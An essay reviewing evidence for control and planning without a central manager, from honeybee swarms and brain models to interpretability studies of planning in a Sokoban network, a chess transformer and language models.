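In *Control without Controllers*, Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2017) question the assumption that control needs its own brain region. They think modular theories are attractive partly because control and basic processing are different concepts, so it seems natural to assign them to different parts of the brain. They propose instead that the same units do both. Many dispersed units follow simple rules for interacting with each other, and control often results from those interactions. Because such systems are unintuitive, they first review some that biologists understand well, including insect colonies, and then look for signs of similar organisation in published research on the brain. The paper contains no new experiments.

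A honeybee swarm choosing a nest is a good example of how this could work. In spring the queen leaves the old nest with thousands of bees, and scouts search for a new site. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to visit the site. A scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a bee dancing for another, and a bee that receives several stop signals becomes uncommitted. The swarm decides when the scouts committed to one site reach a quorum.

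*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses a standard model of this process. Suppose that there are two sites, A and B. If $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of scouts committed to each, and $u$ is the uncommitted fraction, then support for A changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \gamma_A u - \alpha_A a + \rho_A u a - \beta_B a b$$

The terms represent, in order, scouts that discover the site themselves, scouts that lose interest, scouts recruited by dancers, and scouts removed by stop signals from supporters of the rival site. Support for B follows the same equation with the letters swapped.

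An invented example shows the effect of the last two terms. Of 100 scouts, 40 favour site A, 20 favour site B and 40 are uncommitted. If $\rho$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1.5 for both sites, and the first two terms are ignored, A's supporters recruit 16 scouts in one round and B's recruit 8. Stop signals remove 12 from each camp, because the number depends on how often the two camps meet. That leaves A with 44 and B with 16, and after another round A has about 51 and B about 12. If the quorum were half the scouts, the swarm would now choose A. The stop signals remove the same number from each camp, but this is a much larger share of the smaller camp, and the larger camp then recruits most of the bees they release.

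A poor site that scouts find first doesn't necessarily win. If B were the better site and its dancers were three times as effective, B would catch up with A after two rounds from the same starting numbers.

The biologist Thomas Seeley tested the stop signal, in which one bee butts another, by giving a swarm two nest boxes and marking each scout pink or yellow according to the box it had visited. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Honeybee Democracy* (2012) reported that scouts almost exclusively butted dancers marked with the other color. Visscher and Scott Camazine conclude that the swarm's decision depends on limited individual tasks and feedback, without needing any bee to make a complex comparison of sites.

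So a group can choose well with no manager. The choice also involves no planning in the sense used here, since neither a scout nor the swarm has to predict the consequences of moving in. Visscher and Camazine add that natural selection shaped the rules, including when a scout drops out and whom it follows. The colony therefore didn't have to discover a working set of rules itself.

Another caution comes from *Temnothorax* ants, which also choose nests collectively. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* shows that a single worker can make the colony's whole decision if it has timely access to all the options. Workers usually lack that access, so they share the work. But a few well-informed members could sometimes make a decision that looks collective, and an observer who saw only the outcome couldn't tell the difference. The comparison with neurons is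 also limited because, as Feinerman (2017) points out, an insect can move about and make decisions on its own.

### Is the brain's control distributed?

Researchers still disagree about whether the brain has one executive controller, many, or none, which Badre, in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, calls one of the oldest questions in the field. Zink and colleagues favour the distributed view because efforts to pin control to particular regions have produced no breakthrough. This argument is weak by itself, since a region can be hard to find for other reasons. Huang and Bechtel, in *A Phylogenetic Perspective on Distributed Decision-Making Mechanisms*, argue from evolution that many decision mechanisms control human behaviour and that they don't form a single chain of command. Zhou, Ochsner and Bassett (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, add that ideas about power, morality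 and rationality have become mixed up with scientific definitions of control, which may make researchers too ready to look for a single controller.

Removing a supposed controller is a more direct test, and in rats the results conflict. *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex* (Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues, 2025) reports that control can continue without the medial prefrontal cortex, which many researchers had thought central to it. The earlier *Transient Inactivation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Ventral Hippocampus* reports that rats on a rotating arena became worse at avoiding a punished area when a drug temporarily silenced the same region, though they moved around as much as before. Silencing part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, also impaired them. The results may conflict because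 a brain can adjust to a permanent loss but not to a sudden, brief one. The tasks may also have needed different kinds of control.

The parts of a distributed system can be roughly interchangeable, like the scouts in a swarm, or specialised. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* (Marche, Trudel and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit for flexible task control in macaques that spans several brain areas with specialised roles. Such a circuit could still be a manager, because it is smaller than the whole brain and could direct the rest.

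The essay *Emergence in the brain, Part II* describes a stronger possibility, that some functions belong only to a coalition of regions and no single region performs a definable part of them. In its example, an area in the frontal cortex and one in the parietal cortex together sustain the activity that a monkey uses to remember where to look. It also gives the sceptical reply that each area may have a well-defined function that nobody has identified yet. If the coalition view is right, searching a brain or an artificial network for a manager one component at a time could miss it.

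### Learning when to open a gate

*Banishing the Homunculus*, by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, offers a model in which the brain learns much of its executive control. In this model, control is a by-product of working memory. The prefrontal cortex keeps a goal or an instruction active, and that activity biases processing elsewhere in the brain. The problem is then how the brain learns what to keep active and when to replace it.

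The main example is a task in which a person sees a series of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, the person must press the right-hand button for an X that comes straight after an A. If it was 2, the target is a Y straight after a B. The person presses the left-hand button for anything else or ignores it. The person has to remember the digit for a long time while repeatedly replacing the letters held in memory.

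Holding on to information and updating it quickly are conflicting demands, so the model has gates. The prefrontal cortex contains small, fairly isolated groups of neurons called stripes, and each stripe has its own loop through the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. By default, the output of the basal ganglia suppresses the loop and keeps the gate closed. When "Go" neurons in the loop fire, they suppress that suppression, and the stripe can take in something new. "NoGo" neurons work against this. Suppose that the series is 1, C, A, X:

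- The 1 triggers Go neurons for one stripe, which stores it.
- The C triggers none, so it causes only brief activity and the 1 stays in place.
- The A triggers Go neurons for a second stripe, which stores it.
- When the X arrives, the stored 1 and A together with the X are enough to trigger the right-hand button.

The model learns from scratch which symbols to store. It learns from dopamine, a chemical messenger whose release rises when outcomes are better than expected and falls when they are worse. In the model, a rise strengthens the Go connections that were active, and a fall strengthens the NoGo ones.

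The model has to learn to store the 1 even though the reward for doing so comes several symbols later. It does this using a known property of dopamine neurons, which come to fire at the first sign of a coming reward. At first a stripe stores the 1 by chance, and occasionally a reward follows while the 1 is still stored. The dopamine system gradually learns that this stored item predicts reward, and dopamine begins to rise when the 1 appears, in time to strengthen the Go neurons that store it. Hazy and colleagues report that the model learns the whole task by trial and error.

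They also tested some of the model's predictions on people. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine, and medication raises it. As predicted, patients on medication learned more from good outcomes, while patients off it learned more from bad ones. This is good evidence for the Go and NoGo learning mechanism, but only indirect evidence about whether gating explains executive control as a whole.

The theory is still developing. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024), a version of the model also learns to store several items efficiently. According to the essay *Cognitive Control*, such models can reuse a gating policy from one task in a new one, which is important because a manager has to work on more than one task.

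### A learning system that trains another

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, start with much less structure. They represent the prefrontal cortex and the areas it connects with as a single recurrent network, in most of the simulations an LSTM with 48 units. At each step, the network receives what it currently observes, its own last action and the reward that followed. It produces its next action and an estimate $V$ of the reward to come. Training is model-free and uses a dopamine-like prediction error,

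$$\delta_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, and $R_t$ is the reward that actually follows, with later rewards counting for less. A positive error makes the action more likely in future.

Crucially, the network faces a family of related tasks. In the simplest, it chooses repeatedly between two levers that give rewards with different probabilities. These probabilities change with each new episode, so the network can't do well by always preferring the same lever. The weights that earn the most reward let the network try both levers, remember the results in its activity and settle on the better one.

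After training the network, Wang and colleagues froze its weights and gave it new pairs of levers. It still learned which lever was better, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the problem. Since its weights could no longer change, this learning had to take place in its activity. The slow training procedure had produced a second, faster learning procedure. In another simulation, the network learned faster when the payoffs were unstable, as people do. Its learning rates in that simulation were thousands of times higher than the rate used to train its weights.

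The result closest to planning comes from a task with two stages. The first action usually leads to state 1 and occasionally to state 2, and the second action does the reverse. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time. Suppose the first action happens to lead to state 2 and is rewarded. A system that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose the first action again, but one that takes account of how the task works will switch to the second, which usually leads to state 2. The trained network switched, although its training algorithm had no model of the task.

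That is not yet planning in Bush and colleagues' sense. The network could have compared the likely consequences of each action or learned a rule such as "when state 2 is yielding rewards, take the second action", and its behaviour would look much the same. The network also has no manager, as far as anyone has shown. It is one densely connected block with no separate modules to direct, and Wang and colleagues say that later work should address the lack of distinct prefrontal regions.

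Only 14 of 50 training runs reached the best level of performance on a harder version with images, which was based on a classic experiment with monkeys.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Each model includes a good deal that its makers put there:

| | Gating model | Meta-reinforcement-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied structure | Separate stripes, a gate for each, neurons that hold their activity, connections from the stripes to other areas | One recurrent network whose units have gates |
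| Supplied training | A dopamine-like learning rule and a reward | A model-free algorithm, a reward and a family of related tasks |
| Supplied information | The current symbol | The current observation, last action and last reward |
| Learned | What to store, when, and in which stripe | How to explore, estimate value and learn quickly from recent results |

The gating model needs no homunculus to operate its gates, but the gates were built in from the start, so it isn't a case of an emergent manager. The meta-reinforcement-learning model is better evidence for emergence, because no part of its structure was set aside for a second learning procedure.

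Real brains may be closer to the gating model. *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, a review by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, describes a class of prefrontal neurons with dense connections to each other and receptors that help them stay active. Evolution greatly expanded this wiring in primates. The review also suggests that the ability to hold information in mind first evolved to keep emotionally important goals active. If so, a newborn brain already has tissue suited to executive control, and childhood experience teaches the brain how to use it. An artificial network with uniform layers starts without this specialized structure. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in The Transmitter, similarly attributes animals' ability to pursue goals to hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

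Recurrence is another difference. Both models depend on activity that circulates and persists, and Wang and colleagues found that their effect appears only if the network can hold information for long enough and receives its recent actions and rewards as input. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token. It can still use earlier results by attending to previous tokens and by reading text it has already written, so the lack of recurrence doesn't rule out control. But a finding about circulating activity in the prefrontal cortex doesn't necessarily apply to transformers.

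Resemblances between brains and artificial networks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers in each field have borrowed ideas from the other. The theory that the basal ganglia act as gates drew on the LSTM, an artificial network, and Wang and colleagues then used LSTMs to model the prefrontal cortex. Part of any resemblance between such a model and the theory comes from the LSTM's influence on the theory.

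The brain proves that a parallel network can plan and control itself without a little person inside. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce a manager in a network with no structure suited to the job. An artificial network of 48 units that learned how to learn is more informative than the brain on this second question, because researchers know exactly what it started with.

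## A learned planner in a puzzle-playing network

The best-understood artificial network that has learned to plan plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Nobody gave it a planner or a model of the game. Researchers have decoded its plans, changed them, and found many of the weights that produce them.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, and boxes can't be pulled. A box in a corner is stuck for good because the player can't get behind it, and unless that corner is a target, the player can no longer win. Other mistakes are less obvious, such as leaving a box in a narrow corridor where it cuts the player off from another box that still has to move. The game can go on for dozens of moves after a mistake like this, so always making the push that looks best at the moment is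 a poor strategy.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used Sokoban to test whether a network could learn to plan without any structure designed for planning. Other researchers had built networks that imitated a particular planning method, such as tree search, but the DeepMind team used only standard components and model-free reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

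Their design is called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. For every square, each of three layers stores 32 numbers. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so it works like a map. When a layer updates a square, it uses the current values at that square and its immediate neighbours, and it applies the same weights everywhere on the board. One run through all three layers is a tick, and the network runs three ticks before each move. If $s$ is the memory, $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at move $t$, and $f$ is one tick, then

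$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The memory carries over to the next move, so a calculation can continue while the player walks about.

Two parts of the design aren't local. Each layer receives a summary of its own channels over the whole board, and a final block of weights combines all the squares to choose the player's move. The summary doesn't seem essential. When Guez and colleagues removed it, the network learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good.

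Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One sign was that the network coped with seven boxes after training only on four, losing 3.5 percent in performance. Another was that it solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels when the experimenters made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which gave the network more ticks but no new information. A flat LSTM, a simpler recurrent network whose memory had no board layout, did not improve with the extra steps.

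Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, later trained their own DRC network and measured a similar gain. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they report that six extra thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 percent. In the levels that the network solved only with the extra thinking time, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in its failed attempts. Such a push earns a point at once but can make the level impossible.

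Learned habits that take several ticks to compute could produce all of this too, so researchers also looked at the network's internal activity.

### Decoding the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC network, for 250 million moves, and looked for two concepts at each square:

- from which side the player will next step onto the square, if ever;
- in which direction the player will next push a box off the square, if ever.

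The right answers depend on how the rest of the game goes, so a probe that gets them right must be predicting behaviour, sometimes a long way ahead. Each concept has five possible answers, the four directions and "never", and a probe that reads a single square needs only 160 weights. These probes did far better than comparison probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input hardly helped, although it helped the comparison probes a lot. The network therefore seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

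The probes' outputs, drawn on the board as arrows, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, usually with a few mistakes. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. This resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet.

The arrows also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player couldn't have reached the far side of the box to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced the short one. Bush and colleagues made these observations by eye, on levels they had designed to make plans visible, so this is the least rigorous part of their evidence.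 But a measurement over 1,000 games supports it. When the player had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

The interventions are much stronger evidence. The team built 200 levels for redirecting the player and another 200 for redirecting a box. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a single directional vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

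| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors' results varied widely, so the advantage for the box's route is not very impressive in layer 1, but it is hard to doubt in layer 3. The experimenters added only the first arrow of the long route, and the network filled in the others, producing a new route that solved the level. This wouldn't happen if the decoded arrows only recorded what the player was already going to do.

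Results are less tidy on ordinary levels than on handmade ones, which are easier to interpret. Taufeeque, Quirke and their co-authors tried to redirect their network on standard hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box worked 49 percent of the time. The network often did not make a push that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the team counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. Changing the player's planned direction worked only 7 percent of the time, or 21 percent by the more generous count. The box plan probably matters more because most of the player's route follows from it. It also extends far ahead: the probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

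AI systems have since repeated some of the analysis. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents without web access a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans. Du and Chung had divided the Bush paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them. They did best on the probing results and didn't find the bidirectional planning. This is only modest support, because the agents trained no new networks and Chung also co-wrote the Bush paper.

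### Rules that extend and prune a route

Probes show where the plan is but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of the FAR.AI network, which had trained for 2 billion steps. The Bush results come from a separately trained network with the same architecture. The two teams shared one researcher, but their agreement still makes it less likely that the planning was a quirk of one network. The FAR.AI team also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks.

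The three layers have 96 channels between them. The team inspected each one and identified 59 path channels, which hold the plan. Twenty of these represent box pushes in a particular direction, ten represent the player's steps, and the other 29 combine directions. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the player will push a box to the right from there. Researchers can read this value without training a probe.

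To test the labels, the team erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the board but couldn't keep its own part of a plan from one move to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

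The plan develops through kernels, which are small grids of weights. To apply a kernel at a square, the network multiplies each value in the surrounding 3×3 block by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. A layer's new values $h$ depend on several such sums. One of them is

$$o = \tanh\left(W_e * e + W_1 * h_{\text{below}} + W_2 * h_{\text{before}} + b\right), \qquad h = o\,\tanh(c)$$

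Here $*$ means applying a kernel at every square, $e$ is the encoded picture, $h_{\text{below}}$ comes from the layer below, and $h_{\text{before}}$ is the same layer's value one tick earlier. The constant $b$ is learned, $c$ is the layer's other stored quantity, and $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Since $o$ can be negative, a path channel can represent both a push that belongs in the plan and one that doesn't.

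Planning starts when the kernels in $W_e$, applied to the picture, switch on a few arrows around the boxes, the player and the targets. Other kernels in $W_1$ and $W_2$, which the paper calls plan-extension kernels, then extend these arrows into routes. A forward kernel in a "box right" channel copies an arrow one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, where the box would have to come from. The kernels that copy an arrow from one direction's channel into another's are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. The kernels therefore encode where each push leads, which is part of a model of the game. The network learned this without being trained to predict anything about the board.

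Walls produce negative values, and the same extension kernels carry those values back along a route. This removes a route that leads nowhere and lets the network extend another. The researchers tested this on a large level where the network first extended a route into a wall and then backtracked. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan went straight through the wall. In similar cases from 512 other levels, the same change preserved the part of the plan that would otherwise have been removed 85 percent of the time in channels that store pushes far in the future. In channels for the next ten or so steps, it did so 49 percent of the time, probably because negative values have other uses there.

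### A plan traced by hand

A small invented example shows how these rules can solve a puzzle. It uses whole numbers instead of the network's graded values, leaves out the player, and allows only pushes to the right and down. The box is on A, T is the target, # is a wall, and more walls surround the grid.

```
A  B  C
D  #  #
E  F  T
```

Each push has a value of 1 if it belongs to a possible route, −1 if it doesn't work, and 0 if no route has reached it yet. At the start, the picture gives a 1 to both pushes off A and to the push from F onto the target, which keeps its 1 throughout. At each tick, the same rules apply at every square, using only the neighbouring values from the tick before:

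- A push at 0 changes if it would continue a push at 1 or lead into one. It becomes −1 if a wall blocks it, and 1 otherwise.
- A push at 1 becomes −1 if every push that could follow it is at −1.

| Tick | A right | B right | C right or down | A down | D down | E right | F right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
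| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At tick 1, the route growing down from the box meets the one growing back from the target, because pushing down from D puts the box on E, where a push to the right is already active. The rival route still looks just as good from A. It reaches the dead end at C on tick 2, and the −1 then travels back through B to A. After four ticks, only the correct push off A is left. No square ever held the whole route, and no higher-level component compared the two routes.

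If both routes had been open, these rules would have left two arrows on A. The real network settles such ties with a winner-takes-all mechanism. Path channels for different directions have negative weights between them, so the strongest arrow on a square suppresses the others. Taufeeque, Tucker and their co-authors built a level with two equally good routes, one of which was very slightly stronger and eliminated the other within two moves. When they removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

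The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because a short route tends to connect first, and winner-takes-all then removes the other. It doesn't seem to measure the routes' lengths. The team showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network took the longer one, but it took the shorter one when a third square was missing from the longer route.

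This makes it harder to say whether the network evaluates its plans, which planning requires. The network does reject routes that fail and select among rivals. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it performed no explicit search, partly because they couldn't find a value stored for each plan. The later work suggests they couldn't find one because the evaluation is spread over the arrows, whose strength reflects both where a route goes and how well it is doing. I would count that as a crude kind of evaluation by predicted consequences.

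### Planning without a separate planner

The network plans a route without a separate planner. It applies the same weights to each square's surroundings, and a route forms when the results agree. This is the possibility raised at the start, that many local parts could each extend their own stretch of a plan.

To turn the plan into a move, a few channels pick out the arrow on the player's square. Others copy that arrow across the whole board, where the final block of weights uses it to choose the next step. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the player's next action more than 98 percent of the time by editing either set. Both sets act after the planning and don't determine which routes the squares extend.

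Local interactions also handle some of the sequencing, without a scheduler. Suppose one box must cross a square moving right, and another must later cross the same square moving down. The second push is stored in a long-term channel. While the first push is pending, its arrow blocks the second from entering the short-term channel. Once the first push has happened, its arrow disappears and the second push enters the short-term channel.

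Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how or when the network switches between boxes. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Deciding which job to work on is a typical task for a manager. Local competition between arrows might be enough to make that decision, but nobody has shown that it is. The team also couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and small changes to the level that should make no difference sometimes change the plan.

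The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing" and argue that it gives the plan time to develop. Most of it happens in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the decoded plan is worse than usual when pacing begins and then improves about 60 percent faster than at comparable moments. Making the player stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the team trained networks that could also wait in place for a smaller penalty, waiting replaced many of the circles.

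The experiments are good evidence of what pacing achieves, but they don't identify what triggers it. Pacing looks like the work of a supervisor that checks the plan and delays the first push until the plan is ready. The cause could also be simpler, such as no arrow being strong enough to start a push.

There is strong evidence that the network plans, but weaker evidence that it has no manager. Researchers have explained how it forms routes without one, but not everything else it does. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. A mesa-optimiser doesn't need a manager either, because the whole network can do the searching.

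### How much the grid contributed

The DRC's designers didn't build a planner, but they did build something well suited to Sokoban. The memory lines up with the board, information travels between neighbouring squares just as boxes do, and repeated ticks let a route grow one square at a time. Guez and colleagues compared several architectures after a billion steps of training:

| Network | Test levels solved (%) |
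|---|---|
| DRC | 99 |
| ResNet, a deep network of convolutional layers | 96 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 92 |
| I2A, which uses a learned model to imagine the future | 84 |
| Flat LSTM with three layers and three ticks | 74 |
| ATreeC, built like a search tree | 57 |
| VIN, built to imitate a standard planning algorithm | 56 |

The flat LSTM had as many layers and ticks as the DRC and slightly more weights, so recurrence alone wasn't enough. Its memory isn't laid out in squares like the board, so it would have to learn separately for each part of the board what a DRC kernel learns once. The networks designed around a planning method did worse than the general-purpose convolutional ones, which counts against the idea that the DRC succeeded because its designers had built in a planning algorithm. The DRC's advantage seems to have been a layout that made a planning algorithm easy to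 learn.

The network had to learn what its design didn't specify, such as using one channel for "box right" and another for "box down", and making walls produce negative values that travel backward. The winner-takes-all weights appeared within the first 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total.

Other results suggest that the exact DRC design isn't necessary. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a ResNet that played Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a DRC network that played a version of Pac-Man. But both are convolutional networks playing games on a grid. The team says it remains unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

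The layout also limits what we can conclude about modules from this case. The programs in Hearsay-II had different skills, while the squares of a DRC network all follow the same rules and differ only in position. The channels have different functions, but they operate at every square and developed together. Specialized modules with no shared map might find it much harder to assemble a plan this way, or might need a manager to do it.

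### Look-ahead in chess networks

The second case is a chess network, which is larger and has no recurrence. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It chooses a move in a single pass, yet still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Each of the 64 squares has its own vector, which each layer updates, as each token does in a language model, and attention can move information between any two squares in one step.

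Many chess positions don't require looking ahead, so the team selected ones that probably do. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They counted each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second.

They then made a small change to each position that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, and copied the activity at one square from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original. In layer 10, copying the activity at the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. Leela's choice of a first move therefore depended on information stored at the square where a later move would land.

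The team also found one route this information takes through the network's attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information between positions. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart, and seem to help work out what a piece could do from its future square. A simple probe also identified the correct third move 92 percent of the time.

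These results show that Leela looks ahead in some positions, which is less than Bush and colleagues showed for Sokoban. The experiments used only puzzles that Leela solved, and the selection favoured sacrifices, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also did not show Leela forming a bad line of play and rejecting it. The head in the twelfth layer is important, but it moves information between squares, and there is no sign that it directs the other heads.

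*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela's final output gives the correct move only a small probability. It repeats the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, roughly Leela's habits of favoring moves that tend to be good, override the look-ahead. In those positions, Leela would fail the last condition for planning, that the plan influences the action.

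## Planning ahead inside language models

A player who never looks ahead usually loses at Sokoban and chess, but it is less clear why a language model would need to look ahead. For most of its training, it learns only to predict the next token of existing text, and it later writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. It could choose each word based only on the words already there, or it could settle on a later word first and choose the words in between to lead up to it.

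The loss allows for both. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the loss for a text is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term in the training loss concerns a single token. But attention lets the model use, at later positions, what it computed at earlier ones, so gradient descent can strengthen a computation at one position because it improves a prediction several tokens later. Unlike the DRC network, a transformer has no built-in map of its task, so planning in a transformer would be better evidence that a general-purpose design can learn to plan.

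### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Rhyme is a good test of planning because the last word of a line has to fit both the sound of the previous line and the sense of its own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company, completed a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, working out the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

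To follow the computation, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model that uses 30 million features. Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced each other on this prompt, then tested these influences by changing the same features in the original model.

Before the model wrote any of the second line, the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, which marks the end of the first line. These features later raised the probability of "rabbit" as the final word. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which made the earlier word "like" more probable.

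When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote towards "habit" instead. The new line, which Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) quote in *What's the plan?*, was "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the original comparison to a rabbit. When the team injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, the model ended the line with "green" even though it didn't rhyme. This worked at the newline token, but the same change had no effect at other positions.

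In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote about the peaceful night. It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected, and described the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit when "rabbit" was injected. Both new lines make sense, so the injection changed more than the last word.

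This is strong evidence that one model sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the substitute missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Maar and colleagues add that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model's weights aren't public.

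### How "an" can depend on "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rhyme result into a definition that researchers can test on other models. On their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that does two things:

- it causes the model to write that word later (forward planning);
- it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

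The second condition rules out many cases of early knowledge. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" first no matter what the capital was called, so it isn't planning backward from "Austin".

The English article is about the smallest case that meets both conditions. Suppose that a model has to complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model has to write the article first although the noun determines it. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, Hanna and Ameisen traced the following steps:

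1. At the word "is", the description activates features for "accountant".
2. Those features activate others that promote "an".
3. The model writes "an", which is the backward part of the plan.
4. The model writes "accountant", which is the forward part.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "a" a score of 2 and "an" a score of 0, because "a" is much more common. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. If the "accountant" features add 3 to the score for "an", its probability rises to 73 percent. If a researcher sets the features to zero, it falls back to 12 percent and the model writes "a". In a smaller model, the features might add only 0.5, which leaves "an" at 18 percent, but making them five times as strong would raise it to 62 percent. Before a noun such as "biologist", the model can write "a" without help from such features, because "a" already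 has the higher score.

The test used descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 105 of which needed "an". When "a" was correct, every model from 0.6 to 14 billion weights (0.6B to 14B) chose it more than 80 percent of the time. Only the 14B model did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had wrongly chosen "a", including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", and multiplying random features didn't help.

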